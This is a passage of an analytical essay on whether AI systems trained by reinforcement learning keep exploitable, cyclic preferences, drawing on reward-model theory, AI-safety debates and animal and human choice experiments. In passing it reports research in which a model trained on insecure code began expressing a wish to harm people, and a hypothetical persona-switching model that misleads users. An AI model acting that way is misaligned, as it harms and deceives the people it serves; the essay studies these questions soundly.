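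The push also depends on how settled the agent's behaviour is. In a simple model, the probability of looping, p, is a logistic function of a single adjustable value, and the push on that value is f × c × p × (1 − p). When the agent loops half the time, p × (1 − p) is 0.25. When it loops 99.9% of the time, p × (1 − p) is about 0.001, so the push is about 250 times weaker, even though the agent loses twice as much. The push weakens because the algorithm learns by comparing better attempts with worse ones, and an agent that almost always loops rarely produces a better attempt.

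Razin and colleagues proved a general version of this for language models. The expected update from an input shrinks towards zero as the spread of rewards among the model's answers shrinks, even if all those answers are bad. The theorem gives an upper limit on the update, so it does not show that the two are exactly proportional. They then studied seven text-generation datasets using two small models, GPT-2 and T5-base. In three of the datasets, many inputs had low rewards with almost no spread, and reinforcement learning did little to improve the answers to them. Neither a higher learning rate nor Adam, the standard optimiser, adequately fixed this. Adam rescales the update from a whole batch of inputs, so the low-spread inputs still contribute as small a share of it as before.

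Showing the model good answers before reinforcement learning worked better. On some datasets, a short round of training on examples for 1% of the inputs let reinforcement learning reach 96% of the reward it reached after training on examples for all of them. A developer who wanted to remove a settled trading loop could likewise start with a few demonstrations of refusing the trades, so that the algorithm has some refusals to reinforce.

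Some algorithms divide each difference in reward by the spread of rewards among several attempts at the same task. If the attempts differ only in whether the agent went round the loop, a loss of 0.03 then has as much effect as a loss of 1. How often the agent loops still matters, and if it loops on every attempt, the algorithm still can't compare looping with not looping.

### When the raters' verdicts form a cycle

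In the simulated market, a program counts the cents. When the reward comes from people's opinions, a reward model stands between the raters and the language model, and its form limits what it can learn from them. Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula, which gives the probability that a rater prefers answer y to answer y′ as

P(y over y′) = exp(r(y)) / (exp(r(y)) + exp(r(y′))),

where r is the score. It is easier to see what this implies in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. Log-odds of zero mean an even chance, and positive log-odds mean that the event is more likely than not. On this formula, the log-odds that a rater prefers y to y′ are simply r(y) − r(y′). As with any set of scores, these can't reproduce a cycle.

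Raters can produce such a cycle even if each is consistent. Suppose one third rank three answers A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. This is the Condorcet paradox from voting theory. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) proved in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, leaving ties aside, scores of any kind can reproduce the majority's preferences if and only if those preferences contain no cycle.

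If raters compare all three pairs equally often, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores in this example are equal, so the reward model predicts an even split for every pair, although the real split is two to one. If they never compare C with A, the scores fall by ln 2 from A to B and again from B to C. The model then predicts that 80% of raters would prefer A to C, but only a third do. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, proved that whenever Bradley–Terry scores can't fit the raters' preferences exactly, the best scores depend on which answers the raters saw. The resulting order is consistent, but it partly reflects which comparisons the raters made.

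Liu and colleagues also estimated how common cycles are. With three answers, about 6% of the possible ways to divide a population among the six rankings produce a cycle. As the number of answers grows, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1, provided that there are at least three raters and each draws a ranking at random from a certain family of distributions. Real raters agree about many answers for good reasons, so the assumption of random rankings probably overstates the problem. A single cycle among hundreds of answers also matters little if it involves three answers that nobody would choose.

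Nash learning from human feedback, the method that Munos and colleagues proposed, trains a network that takes two answers at once and estimates the probability that a person would prefer the first, instead of giving each answer a single score. This network can represent a cycle, in which a is preferred to b, b to c and c to a. *Direct Nash Optimization* (2024), a later paper on the same approach, even allows for the extreme case in which every person has these cyclic preferences. The language model then plays a game against a rival that also produces answers, and the goal of each is to produce the preferred answer. Training aims at the game's Nash equilibrium, a way of answering that no rival can beat more than half the time.

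In the example with three groups of raters, the Nash equilibrium is to give each answer a third of the time. Against any single answer, this mixture wins, loses and ties equally often on average, so its win rate is one half. Any fixed answer would lose two thirds of the time to one of the others. Munos and colleagues show in a similar case that the mixture also changes smoothly. Its proportions hardly move when one group of raters goes from very slightly smaller than the rest to very slightly larger, whereas a model trained on scores switches from always giving one answer to always giving another.

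Mixing occurs only when no single answer beats all the others. In an example from Liu and colleagues, three answers form a cycle but a fourth beats each of them by a narrow majority, and Nash learning settles on the fourth. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) argues that mixing is fairer, because a single fixed answer can't reflect a population with no agreed favourite. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) applies the approach beyond text, to diffusion models, the kind of network behind many image generators.

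The theorem concerns several answers to one prompt, so it does not show that scores protect a language model from cycles or that Nash learning exposes it to them. A trader's offers are three different prompts, asking for a choice between A and B, then B and C, then C and A. A reward model scores each answer together with its prompt, so it can score "A" higher in the first case, "B" in the second and "C" in the third without contradiction. If raters judge these answers by their own tastes and their majority verdicts form a cycle, an ordinary reward model can learn the verdicts, and training will teach the language model the cycle. Scores rule this out only if each item gets the same score whatever the alternative.

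### What reward training does to a cycle that is already there

Suppose the reward depends only on the item chosen, as it would if a program assigned a value to whatever the agent ended up holding. Suppose also that the language model already has cyclic preferences before this training begins.

Developers commonly add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, so that the model doesn't drift into strange answers that happen to score well. The penalty is a weight β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new probabilities q have moved from the starting probabilities π₀:

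KL(q, π₀) = Σ q(y) log(q(y) / π₀(y)).

It is zero if the two are identical and positive otherwise. For each prompt, training looks for the q that maximises the expected reward minus β × KL(q, π₀). The solution is

π*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives a short proof. Substituting π* into the objective turns it into β log Z − β × KL(q, π*). The first term does not depend on q, and the second is greatest when q equals π*. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), physicists know this as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, and researchers on language models largely rediscovered results that control theorists had published in the 2000s. The formula also underlies direct preference optimisation, a popular shortcut that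 adjusts the language model on people's comparisons without training a separate reward model. As *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains, the method still assumes that a single score lies behind the comparisons.

Dividing the probability of A by the probability of B removes Z. Taking logarithms then gives a simple rule for the choice between them:

new log-odds of A over B = old log-odds of A over B + (r(A) − r(B))/β.

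The same rule holds for B over C and for C over A. The three reward differences, r(A) − r(B), r(B) − r(C) and r(C) − r(A), sum to zero, so the three log-odds have the same total after training as before. If the model's choices came from fixed scores for the items, as in the Bradley–Terry formula, that total would be zero. A nonzero total is the cyclic part of the model's choices, and this kind of training can't change it. Training can only add differences between the items that outweigh the cyclic part on one of the three pairs.

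For example, suppose the model starts with log-odds of 0.5 on each leg of the cycle, so it picks A over B, B over C and C over A about 62% of the time, and that β is 0.1. The table shows what happens if the reward falls by 0.02 from A to B and again from B to C, and if it falls by 0.03 each time instead.

| Choice | Starting log-odds | After steps of 0.02 | After steps of 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
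| A over B | 0.5 (62%) | 0.7 (67%) | 0.8 (69%) |
| B over C | 0.5 (62%) | 0.7 (67%) | 0.8 (69%) |
| C over A | 0.5 (62%) | 0.1 (52%) | −0.1 (48%) |
| Total | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

If the reward falls by 0.02 from A to B and again from B to C, it clearly ranks A above B above C, yet the trained model still picks C over A more often than not. The cycle breaks once the total fall from A to C exceeds 0.05, which is β times the starting log-odds of C over A, so steps of 0.03 are enough. Even then, the log-odds around the cycle sum to 1.5, so no set of Bradley–Terry scores fits the model's choices exactly.

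Liu and colleagues note that the penalty weight is typically small in practice. If β were 0.01, a fall of more than 0.005 would break the cycle, so reward training should remove most cycles among items whose rewards clearly differ. If the three items earn exactly the same reward, the cycle remains at any weight. We should therefore look for remaining cycles among options with equal or nearly equal rewards.

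A trader can still make money from the cyclic part of the model's preferences. Suppose the items earn equal rewards, each cent lowers the reward by 0.01, and the starting model ignores small fees. A one-cent fee lowers the log-odds of accepting a swap by 0.01/0.1 = 0.1, from 0.5 to 0.4. The trader could charge almost five cents a swap before the model became more likely to refuse than accept. But if such fees come up in training, the reward differences around the loop no longer sum to zero, because the model ends with A minus three cents instead of A. The total log-odds for the loop fall from 1.5 to 1.2. Training with fees can therefore reduce the cyclic part, which training on rewards for the items alone could never do.

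This formula does not include frequency. The exact solution treats each prompt separately, so a prompt that comes up once in 10,000 episodes ends with the same probabilities as it would if it came up constantly. Training would reach this solution if it went on indefinitely and the network could adjust its answer to each prompt independently. Real training stops sooner, and its updates affect many prompts at once. Frequency times lost reward measures how strongly an actual run pushes towards the end point, while the reward difference divided by β determines where the end point is. A rare cycle may remain because training made little progress on it, and a common one may remain because the reward differences were too small to outweigh it.

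### Habits, authors and characters

The derivation takes the starting cycle as given, and pretraining is one place it could come from. A model that learns to continue texts by many writers can reproduce the Condorcet paradox on its own. If a third of the writers who discuss three holiday destinations rank them ABC, a third BCA and a third CAB, a model that imitates them in proportion will choose A over B, B over C and C over A two thirds of the time. Its log-odds will be about 0.69 for each of these choices, even though every writer was consistent. The earlier part of a text usually gives clues about who is writing, which narrows the mixture, but a bare question about which of two things is better gives very few. We have to measure how often language models actually show cycles.

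Reinforcement learning can also leave an agent with several habits instead of one goal. In "Reward is not the optimization target" (2022), the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued against assuming that a trained agent will want reward. Reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and these may be habits that each apply in certain contexts. His argument is still a useful warning against inferring an agent's preferences from its reward function.

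Habits that work well separately can form a cycle. A purchasing agent might learn to choose the cheaper of two suppliers unless the other delivers at least two days sooner. Supplier A charges $100 and takes six days, B charges $110 and takes five, and C charges $120 and takes four. The agent picks A over B and B over C because they are cheaper, but C over A because it is two days faster. If almost every training episode offers two suppliers and ends with the order, this rule may earn close to the best possible reward. An agent with a single goal, such as minimising the price plus $8 for each day of waiting, would rank A first, then B, then C, and would apply that ranking to unfamiliar sequences of offers. Both agents could perform almost equally well in training, and the difference would appear only when someone offered a series of swaps from A to C, C to B, and B back to A.

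There is some reason to expect today's assistants to be more unified than a collection of separate habits. In *The Persona Selection Model*, an essay from the AI company Anthropic, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that pretraining gives a language model the ability to simulate many characters, or personas, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, a training example is evidence about what sort of character would give that answer, and the model then behaves more like that character in general. Its preferences would therefore carry over across situations, including ones that training never covered, because they belong to the same character.

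The evidence for this comes largely from training that had surprisingly broad effects. Researchers trained a model to write insecure code in reply to simple programming requests, and it began to express a desire to harm people, even in conversations unrelated to code. When they changed the requests to ask explicitly for insecure code, the broad effect went away, presumably because complying with a request is not a sign of malice. Other researchers found a direction in models' internal activity that separates the Assistant from other characters, and found the same direction in the models before post-training.

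In one experiment, Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of Anthropic's models, a text in which a user sets one of two tasks depending on a coin toss, and let the model complete the user's message with the result. In one version, heads led to a probability problem, which was among the tasks the model had chosen most often in earlier tests, and tails led to a plan for poisoning a city's water supply, which was among those it had chosen least often. The model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The bias appeared across 50 versions of the text, while the same model before post-training typically gave each result a probability of around 50%. Post-training had taught the model to write the Assistant's replies, but its preferences also showed up when it wrote the user's message. However, the experiment only compared five of the model's favourite tasks with five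 of its least favourite, and a cycle is more likely among options that are close together.

A persona can be stable across contexts and still have inconsistent preferences. Most people in the Allais experiments made choices that violate independence, and a persona that draws on human writing may well make the same choices in every context. The persona selection model gives us a reason to expect that a language model's preferences in one setting will resemble its preferences in another, but that resemblance doesn't show that the preferences fit a single ordering.

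The character is also not perfectly steady. Marks and colleagues report that Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, said no when asked whether 3 + 5 = 8 and then corrected itself, although it had confirmed the sum in its preliminary reasoning. They suspect that the model was combining a habit of answering "no" to such questions with the picture of a knowledgeable assistant. Certain conversations, such as emotional ones, can move a model's internal activity away from the Assistant. The essay also considers the possibility that post-training teaches a model to switch between personas. For example, a model might normally answer as Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, but answer questions about the 2024 Olympics as Bob, who knows nothing after 2020. The system as a whole would then mislead the user even though neither character lies.

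Switching could produce a preference cycle in the same way. If Alice ranks three goods A, B, C and Bob ranks them C, A, B, then a model that answers as Bob when choosing between C and A but as Alice otherwise will pick A over B, B over C and C over A. A training process that never puts the three choices together creates no pressure to change this switching.

Marks and colleagues are unsure how far their model explains current assistants, and they think it could become less useful as developers scale up reinforcement learning, which can teach behaviour that no persona from pretraining had. They had not noticed its predictions of assistants' behaviour getting worse during 2025, when post-training grew substantially. A commenter on the LessWrong version, *the persona selection model*, thought this question especially important and pointed to AI 2027, a scenario in which reinforcement learning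 eventually uses more computing power than pretraining and begins to change the AI's character.

### Three ways for the expectation to fail

In 2019 Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, described three ways Yudkowsky's expectation could turn out false. He didn't think Yudkowsky had meant it to hold without exception, and he gave reasons why each of the three might not last. The three ways lead to different predictions about what a system will do outside its training distribution.

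Dai began with distributional shift, a difference between the situations a system meets in training and those it meets in use. No process can train or test an agent on everything it might encounter, so an agent may behave consistently in familiar situations and inconsistently in very different ones. He cited Jessica Taylor, another AI safety researcher, who argued that in an episode similar to the training episodes, a trained system should act like a rational agent maximising its score, because otherwise some other policy would have scored higher in training. An evaluator can easily test Dai's prediction by offering a system the same series of trades in familiar and unfamiliar goods and checking whether only the unfamiliar goods produce losses. The purchasing agent example suggests that the structure of the offers can be unfamiliar even when the goods are familiar.

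Dai allowed for one exception, an agent trained on such a wide range of situations that it became an explicit maximiser of expected utility. It would then stay consistent in new situations, and a trader would have no more success there than in training. But its utility function might be very hard to predict, because training would have checked it only in the situations it covered. Finding that a system avoids exploitation everywhere would therefore not show that it has the goals its developers intended.

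The people or processes optimising the agent may also keep it inconsistent, either because they prefer it that way or because they don't know an acceptable way to make it consistent. Dai's example was the computer scientist Peter Eckersley's proposal that a system uncertain about morality should pick a moral theory at random for each decision and follow it. Such a system might pay a fee to move a donation from a hospital to a school, and later pay another to move it back. Raters whose majority verdicts form a cycle would be a less deliberate case, since they would reward the inconsistency without knowing it was there. Thornley's proposal to design agents with preferential gaps is deliberate, although a gap need not lead to a loss.

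Here the inconsistency should be just as common in unfamiliar situations as in familiar ones, because it comes from the way the system makes decisions. More training of the same kind won't remove it, but Dai thought the agent itself might. During one moral theory's turn, the agent could change the whole system to favour that theory, or it could merge several theories into something more consistent, on terms acceptable under each. Competition could also force developers to give up an inconsistency they would rather keep, if it put them at enough of a disadvantage.

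Dai's remaining objection concerned computing power. Eric Drexler, a researcher known for his work on nanotechnology, had suggested that optimising AI systems to use little of it would help keep them safe. An agent under that pressure will tolerate an inconsistency if working out the consistent choice takes more computing than the benefit justifies. Its mistakes should cluster where the stakes are low and the reasoning is long, whether or not the situation is familiar, and giving the same system more time to compute should reduce them. Dai expected computing to become very cheap eventually. Developers could still penalise its use more heavily than its real price justified, for the sake of safety, but a competitor who based the penalty on the real price would often end up with the more capable product.

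## Judging whether removing the weakness pays

An exploitable preference can survive training that works against it, because removing a weakness sometimes costs more than it saves. Suppose a company's purchasing agent accepts the three-cent loop, and a trader runs the loop a hundred times a year. The company loses $3 a year, and no company would spend $500 of an engineer's time to save that. If the trader could run the loop a million times a year, the company would lose $30,000, and the repair would be well worth the $500.

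Avoidance is the premise that AGI will not be exploitable. Even if developers make every repair that is worth making, this premise holds only if every exploitable preference is worth removing or if other improvements also make the AGI's preferences consistent.

### Where the pressure comes from

Bales expects three kinds of work to make AI systems more competent. Developers improve training methods and the individual systems they train. People keep, deploy and fund the most capable systems and abandon the rest. AI systems help build later ones, perhaps by producing training data or finding better training algorithms. He accepts that this work would probably make AGI less exploitable than it would otherwise be.

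Each way of removing weaknesses catches only some of them. Developers repair losses that show up in their tests or in customers' complaints. Customers can switch to a product that wastes less money, but if every product was trained on much the same text and has the same preference cycle, they have no better one to switch to. An AI system that helps with development could search far more combinations of goods than a person could, though someone would have to decide the search was worth running.

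Katja Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, described three ways such pressure could act on a real system. An agent that keeps losing what it values has an incentive to reform its own preferences. The people who produce it have an incentive to make it more coherent, and selection processes could have the same effect. Coherent agents may also outcompete incoherent ones.

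Shah objected that any behaviour, even a robot's twitching, maximises some utility function. Grace replied that coherence can matter without ruling out any behaviour, as long as the incentives make some behaviours more likely than others. She also argued that finding a utility function that fits an agent's behaviour does not remove any conflict inside the agent.

In her example, an assistant program agrees to buy its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It then accepts an upgrade to $7 that adds only morning classes, and finally a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week and can't attend the classes. An observer could say that the program wanted exactly this series of deals. But if it wants the user to have a membership, a better membership and more money, and weighs these aims differently in different comparisons, it is wasting a dollar a week by its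 own standards. The program and its makers then both have a reason to change how it chooses.

Grace compares two parked cars to explain how agents that behave alike can differ inside. In the first, a couple are sitting happily together. In the second, one partner wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. Both cars stand still, but the couple who disagree will probably settle the matter and drive off.

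She expects reform to leave an agent with much the same preferences but less conflict among them. An agent that is indifferent to buying a red ball at any price between ten and fifteen blue balls is more likely to settle on a price of twelve than to develop an unrelated desire, such as riding a dolphin. Since it no longer works against itself, it should also become more goal-directed, meaning that it more consistently acts to make certain outcomes likely.

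Ngo replied that Grace had not explained what an agent's inner preferences are. A footnote to Grace's essay tentatively identifies them by the actions they tend to produce, but that definition again depends on behaviour, so Shah's objection applies to it. Ngo compared expected utility to the health points of characters in a computer game. People could prove theorems about health points, which are clearly related to health, but a doctor who tried to design an artificial liver with as many health points as possible would learn little about livers.

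Shah replied that Grace had mistaken his target. He agreed that her argument works for an agent that already cares about reasonably simple things, but he denied that intelligence alone shows that a system cares about anything. He questioned whether GPT-3, a language model from 2020, did. By the end of the exchange, they largely agreed that an agent with weak goals faces some pressure towards stronger ones and that an agent with no goals probably faces none. Neither knew how strong the pressure is for agents in between.

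These objections matter less for predicting exploitation than for predicting goals. Developers can see that a program has paid $6 for a $5 membership without a theory of its inner preferences. They may even want to correct a perfectly consistent agent. Grace imagines a user who refuses to pay $13 for a red ball, after which the user's assistant buys one for $15 because it is Tuesday. The assistant may simply value red balls more on Tuesdays, but together the user and assistant could have had the ball for $2 less.

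The strength of the pressure is harder to judge. Grace points out that people are still not coherent after hundreds of thousands of years, and still make the Allais choices. She also warns against drawing a quick conclusion from this, because computers have rapidly achieved things that took evolution ages, and how hard it is to reform depends on the mechanisms available for it.

### What an exploitable preference costs

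Bales argues that there is no benefit in being immune to exploitation that never happens. Someone has to know about the preference, want to take advantage of it and be able to. If a system has cyclic preferences about a rare mineral, for example, only a trader with access to the mineral can use them. The expected loss over a year is therefore

deals × share of traders who know × share of those who would use it × share of those who can × loss per case.

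Suppose a system makes a million deals a year, one trader in 10,000 knows about its cycle, half of those would use it, and a tenth of those have the right goods. That gives 1,000,000 × 0.0001 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 5 cases a year. The system loses 15 cents a year if each case costs it three cents, and $5,000 if each costs it $1,000.

One trader is enough to make exploitation likely if the system will keep dealing with them, although Bales thinks that many agents would probably have to know about the preference. Even without knowing the preferences in advance, the trader can work out the cycle by making offers and noting which ones the system accepts. This takes little time when the system is a program that answers within seconds.

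A system can also lose without an exploiter, as Omohundro's driver does by circling the bay. Grace describes two people who take turns driving toward different places, and a company that goes through three chief executives, trying to expand into textiles one week and cutting everything outside its main business the next. Bales accepts that ordinary events can cause such losses, but he thinks this justifies removing only the inconsistencies those events are likely to expose. The case for full immunity depends on adversaries, who could target any exploitable preference.

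Adversaries may be a bigger problem for AI systems than for people. Bales raises the possibility that someone could get hold of an AGI's source code, but leaves open how much difference this would make. With a neural network, an adversary would mainly want the weights, the values set during training. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model on their own computers and test it on millions of choices without its developer noticing. They can also restart it after every failed attempt, so earlier failures don't make it more cautious, which a trader can't do with a person.

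Exploitation is also more profitable when a system has many identical copies. Suppose it costs $10,000 to discover an agent's preference cycle, and a trader can take at most $5 from each agent that has it. Studying a single person would lose money, but if a million copies of a model share the cycle, the same research could bring in up to $5 million.

But having many copies also helps the developer. Users of a million copies report problems sooner than users of one, and a single correction can repair every copy the developer controls. The developer can also search for cycles before release, using the same methods as an attacker. The danger is probably greatest when anyone can download the weights, because the developer can't correct copies that other people run.

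Bales also doubts the benefit of consistency because people usually exploit one another without using money pumps. For example, investors make money from those who understand the stock market less well, and nations back their demands with military threats. An exploiter who couldn't use a money pump could therefore try another method.

How much this reduces the benefit depends on how easily exploiters can switch methods. A fraudster has to lie, which can leave evidence for a court, whereas a trader running a money pump can describe every item honestly and charge a price that the system accepts. If that makes the pump less risky than fraud, removing the cycle would protect the system from people unwilling to break the law.

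### What consistency costs

Making a system's preferences more consistent takes time and resources away from other improvements. Bales suggests that if a system keeps losing money to better-informed investors, its developers might do more good by improving its financial reasoning. They would not have to choose if they had enough resources to make every improvement they wanted, but he doubts that they will. Consistency would take little extra work if other training produced it, as when a general habit of checking value for money protects an agent from a loop of losing trades it has never encountered.

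A more basic obstacle is that maximising expected utility exactly can take more computing than any real system has. The formula adds up utilities over every possible state of the world, and the number of states doubles with each yes-or-no fact the agent considers. With 20 such facts, there are about a million states. With 300, there are about 2 × 10^90, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

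Bales cites the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and her colleagues (2018), who argued that this problem also faces agents that merely behave as if maximising expected utility. If an agent's choices always match the solution, something in the agent must have solved the problem, whether or not it used the formula.

Bales does not think this refutes Avoidance. An agent could maximise exactly over a coarser description of the world, though it would then ignore some differences that matter, or it could approximate the full calculation. Avoiding a cycle can also be much easier than choosing well, because even crude scores prevent cycles if each item's score stays the same.

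Fixed scores are harder to maintain when the options are long plans with uncertain results, because the agent may have to estimate their values again for each comparison. Suppose an agent values everything in money and misjudges the difference between any two options by at most one cent. If a trader offers to swap options for a fee, the agent accepts only when the new option, minus the fee, seems at least as good as the old one, so it loses at most one cent per swap. After three swaps that return the agent to its original option, it has lost only the fees, which total at most three cents. Halving the agent's maximum error would halve this limit.

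Approximation therefore protects the agent from a large loss in any one loop, but it doesn't limit how often the loop can run. If the agent makes the same misjudgements every time, it could lose three cents a million times. Bales's revised claim, that AGI will approximate an agent that avoids exploitation, is compatible with such losses.

An agent can limit such losses without removing the cycle by following Thornley's policy. In the three-cent loop, it pays a cent to swap A for C, but then refuses to swap C for B because it likes B less than the A it gave up. It ends up with C and one cent less, which it prefers to where it started. Once the agent follows the policy, removing the cycle saves it much less.

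Bales also considers limiting the claim to situations that a system is likely to meet, or to those where exploitation is a serious risk. AGI might then behave as if maximising expected utility in most of its dealings with people, because it would be immune to the kinds of exploitation people can carry out. This limited immunity would bring much of the benefit and take fewer resources, but it would give less protection against other AI systems, which might find cycles that no person could.

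### Whether a system would repair itself

Omohundro expected advanced systems to remove their own vulnerabilities by changing their code. Bales is unsure that they would, so he bases the case for Avoidance on the work of developing them. A neural network's preferences depend on a vast number of parameters that also affect its other behaviour, not on separate lines of code such as "prefer C to A". A system would therefore probably need further training or a successor to change one preference.

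AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021, primary author Grace) lists what would have to be true for an agent to correct its own incoherence. The agent would have to detect the problem, which may lie in the relations between many preferences that it can't easily inspect. The realistic chance of loss would have to be large enough for the agent to deal with this before other problems. The agent would also have to be able to change its preferences.

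Finally, the prospect of loss would have to motivate the agent to become coherent. An agent that approves of each trade in the three-cent loop could conclude that losing three cents is good, because the loss is equivalent to three trades it wanted. AI Impacts concludes that there is some pressure towards coherence but that, for all we know, it may often be too weak to matter.

Even an agent that can remove the weakness may have a reason not to. Bales imagines an AGI that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and is designing its successor's training. To make the successor's preferences transitive, the AGI has to leave out one of these three. Suppose the successor will prefer A to C. It will then be willing to pay to swap C for A, which the AGI considers the worse of the two.

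The change is more likely to be worth making if the successor will often encounter the loop and will rarely face ordinary choices between A and C. If the successor pays a cent for A instead of C a thousand times a year, the AGI will regard this as $10 spent on a thousand bad choices. If the only benefit is to stop a trader from running the three-cent loop ten times a year, the change saves 30 cents.

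The AGI could try to give up whichever preference matters least, but it may have no stable view of which successor is best. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and is choosing among three possible successors, each of which would reliably bring about a different one of these outcomes. Its preferences among the successors would form the same cycle, so its choice could depend on the order in which it compared them.

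Bales assumes that the AGI cares about which outcomes occur, no matter who brings them about. If it cares only about what it gets itself, a successor's purchases don't give it the same reason to object. The problem also doesn't arise for human developers who don't share the system's preference for C over A, because they lose nothing they value by training it away. The example therefore matters more if AI systems take over decisions about how to train other AI systems.

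### Inconsistency that survived natural selection

Natural selection has had far longer to work on animals than developers have had to work on AI, so animals offer a check on whether strong pressure removes inconsistency. Animals choose consistently in many experiments, but some of these results are weaker than they seem. *Female mate choice in convict cichlids is transitive* reports that 36 of 40 female fish ranked three males without a cycle, based on how long each female spent in front of different males. Three two-way choices can come out in eight ways, and only two of those are cycles, so fish choosing at random would avoid a cycle 75% of the time, compared with the observed 90%.

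The evidence from fruit flies is stronger. *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods* cites an experiment in which male flies chose between pairs of females from ten inbred strains, and their choices ranked all ten strains in a single order. Random choices would produce such an order only about once in ten million times. *Mate choice in fruit flies is rational and adaptive* also linked the males' choices to having more offspring, so choosing consistently seems to have benefited them.

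The nematode *C. elegans*, a worm with about 300 neurons, can be consistent in one setting and inconsistent in another. Its choices between bacterial foods fit a utility function, even in a test that accounts for the amount of food as well as the type. But *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects* reports a preference cycle among three odours. The worms preferred trimethylthiazole to isoamyl alcohol, isoamyl alcohol to diacetyl, and diacetyl to trimethylthiazole. The researchers ruled out the Condorcet paradox as the cause.

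However, the researchers had to find the right combination of doses to get a reliable cycle. If worms seldom meet that combination in the wild, the cycle may do them almost no harm, and selection would do little to remove it. An experimenter who searches for the combination can still produce the cycle at will. The example fits Bales's account of why inconsistencies last, and it illustrates the danger of an adversary who can search a model's choices.

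Other apparent cycles last because they help the animal. In *Violations of transitivity under fitness maximization*, Houston, McNamara and Steer (2007) calculated the best strategy for an animal balancing food against the risk from predators to survive the winter. They compared environments that each offered two of three feeding options, and found that the best choices could violate transitivity.

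An option can be useful as insurance even when an animal doesn't choose it. Suppose an animal can feed in a safe place with little food or a dangerous place with plenty. It may choose the safe place while it has enough fat, because it can move to the dangerous one after a run of bad luck. If the only alternative were another place with little food, the animal would have no such insurance and might need to build up its reserves sooner. The value of the safe place therefore depends on what else is available.

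A trader couldn't turn these choices into a money pump. When the animal in the model chooses between A and B, it assumes that C is unavailable, and a trader who offered A, B and C in turn would change the situation. As in Broome's example of staying at home, the same option counts as a different outcome when the alternative is different.

McNamara, Houston and Peter Trimmer later found a similar effect that doesn't depend on changes in the animal's condition. In their model, the options available now indicate what is likely to be available soon, and some prey takes longer to deal with. An animal that maximises its long-term rate of energy gain can then do best by choosing A over B, B over C and C over A. The University of Bristol's *Inconsistent preferences can be preferred by natural selection* compares this to a property developer who renovates one house at a time. A house that takes longer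 to renovate keeps the developer out of the market for longer, so the best purchase can depend on which other houses are for sale.

Some animals make choices that lose them rewards, at least in the laboratory. In *Irrational choice and the value of information*, Vasconcelos, Monteiro and Kacelnik (2015) offered starlings two options with different chances of a reward. The birds strongly preferred the option with the lower chance if choosing it let them learn immediately whether the reward was coming, although they couldn't use this information. They didn't show this preference when the information came just before the outcome.

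In the wild, early information would often be useful, because a predator that knows its prey will escape can abandon the chase. Suppose a full chase takes ten minutes. The predator catches one kind of prey 50% of the time but learns the outcome only at the end, so it averages one catch every 20 minutes. It catches another kind only 20% of the time, but knows after one minute whether the chase will fail. If it abandons the failing chases, they last 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.8 minutes on average, and it makes a catch every 14 minutes. If an experimenter forced it to finish every chase, it would make a catch only every 50 minutes. Preferring the prey that gives early information therefore increases the predator's catches if it can abandon chases, but reduces them if it can't.

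Houston, McNamara and Steer make the more general point, in *Do we expect natural selection to produce rational behaviour?*, that several rules may work well in the environment where they evolved, and some of them may work very badly in a new one. Dai's point about distributional shift is the counterpart for AI systems.

The amount at stake also seems to matter. *Hunger enhances consistent economic choices in non-human primates* reports that monkeys chose between foods more consistently when they were hungry. One monkey, Ada, made choices that formed several cycles when she was full. She faced most pairs of foods only twice, so some of these cycles may reflect near-random choices between foods she hardly cared about. A full monkey loses little by picking the wrong food, and working out a better choice takes effort. *An Evolutionary Model of Bounded Rationality and Intelligence* argues that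 the biological resources needed for attention, memory and planning limit how much intelligence natural selection will produce.

### People, traders and company boards

People violate the axioms in ways that many other animals apparently do not. Bales takes this observation from the psychologist Keith Stanovich (2013) and uses it to question whether more intelligence will make AI systems less exploitable. A more intelligent agent notices more differences between options, so more of its preferences have to be consistent with each other. Among 10 goods there are 120 groups of three in which its preferences could form a cycle, and among 100 goods there are 161,700.

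A weakness of the comparison between people and animals is that experimenters often give animals simple choices between foods or mates but give people gambles for money. People may be more consistent about other things. In *Transitivity in health utility measurement*, Schmidt and Stolpe (2011) asked people to choose between states of health and, after allowing for occasional mistakes, found no substantial or systematic violations of transitivity. Several earlier experiments with gambles had found such violations.

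Children become more consistent in their choices as they grow up. Harbaugh, Krause and Berry (2001), in *GARP for Kids*, asked seven-year-olds, eleven-year-olds and university students to choose between combinations of snacks and drinks, and checked whether each person's choices contradicted one another. The eleven-year-olds did better than the seven-year-olds and about as well as the students. Some students still contradicted themselves, but the most they could lose was a snack they would have liked a little more, and nobody was using their contradictions to take all their snacks through repeated trades.

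Chu and Chu (1990), in *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*, took people's money in this way. They studied people who chose a likely small prize over an unlikely large one, yet put a higher price on the unlikely prize. Suppose someone values the unlikely prize at $6 and the likely one at $4, but takes the likely one when given a choice. A trader can sell them a ticket for the unlikely prize at $6, swap it for a ticket for the likely prize, and buy that back for $4. The trader has made $2 and can start again. The inconsistency largely disappeared after a few rounds of such trades with real money.

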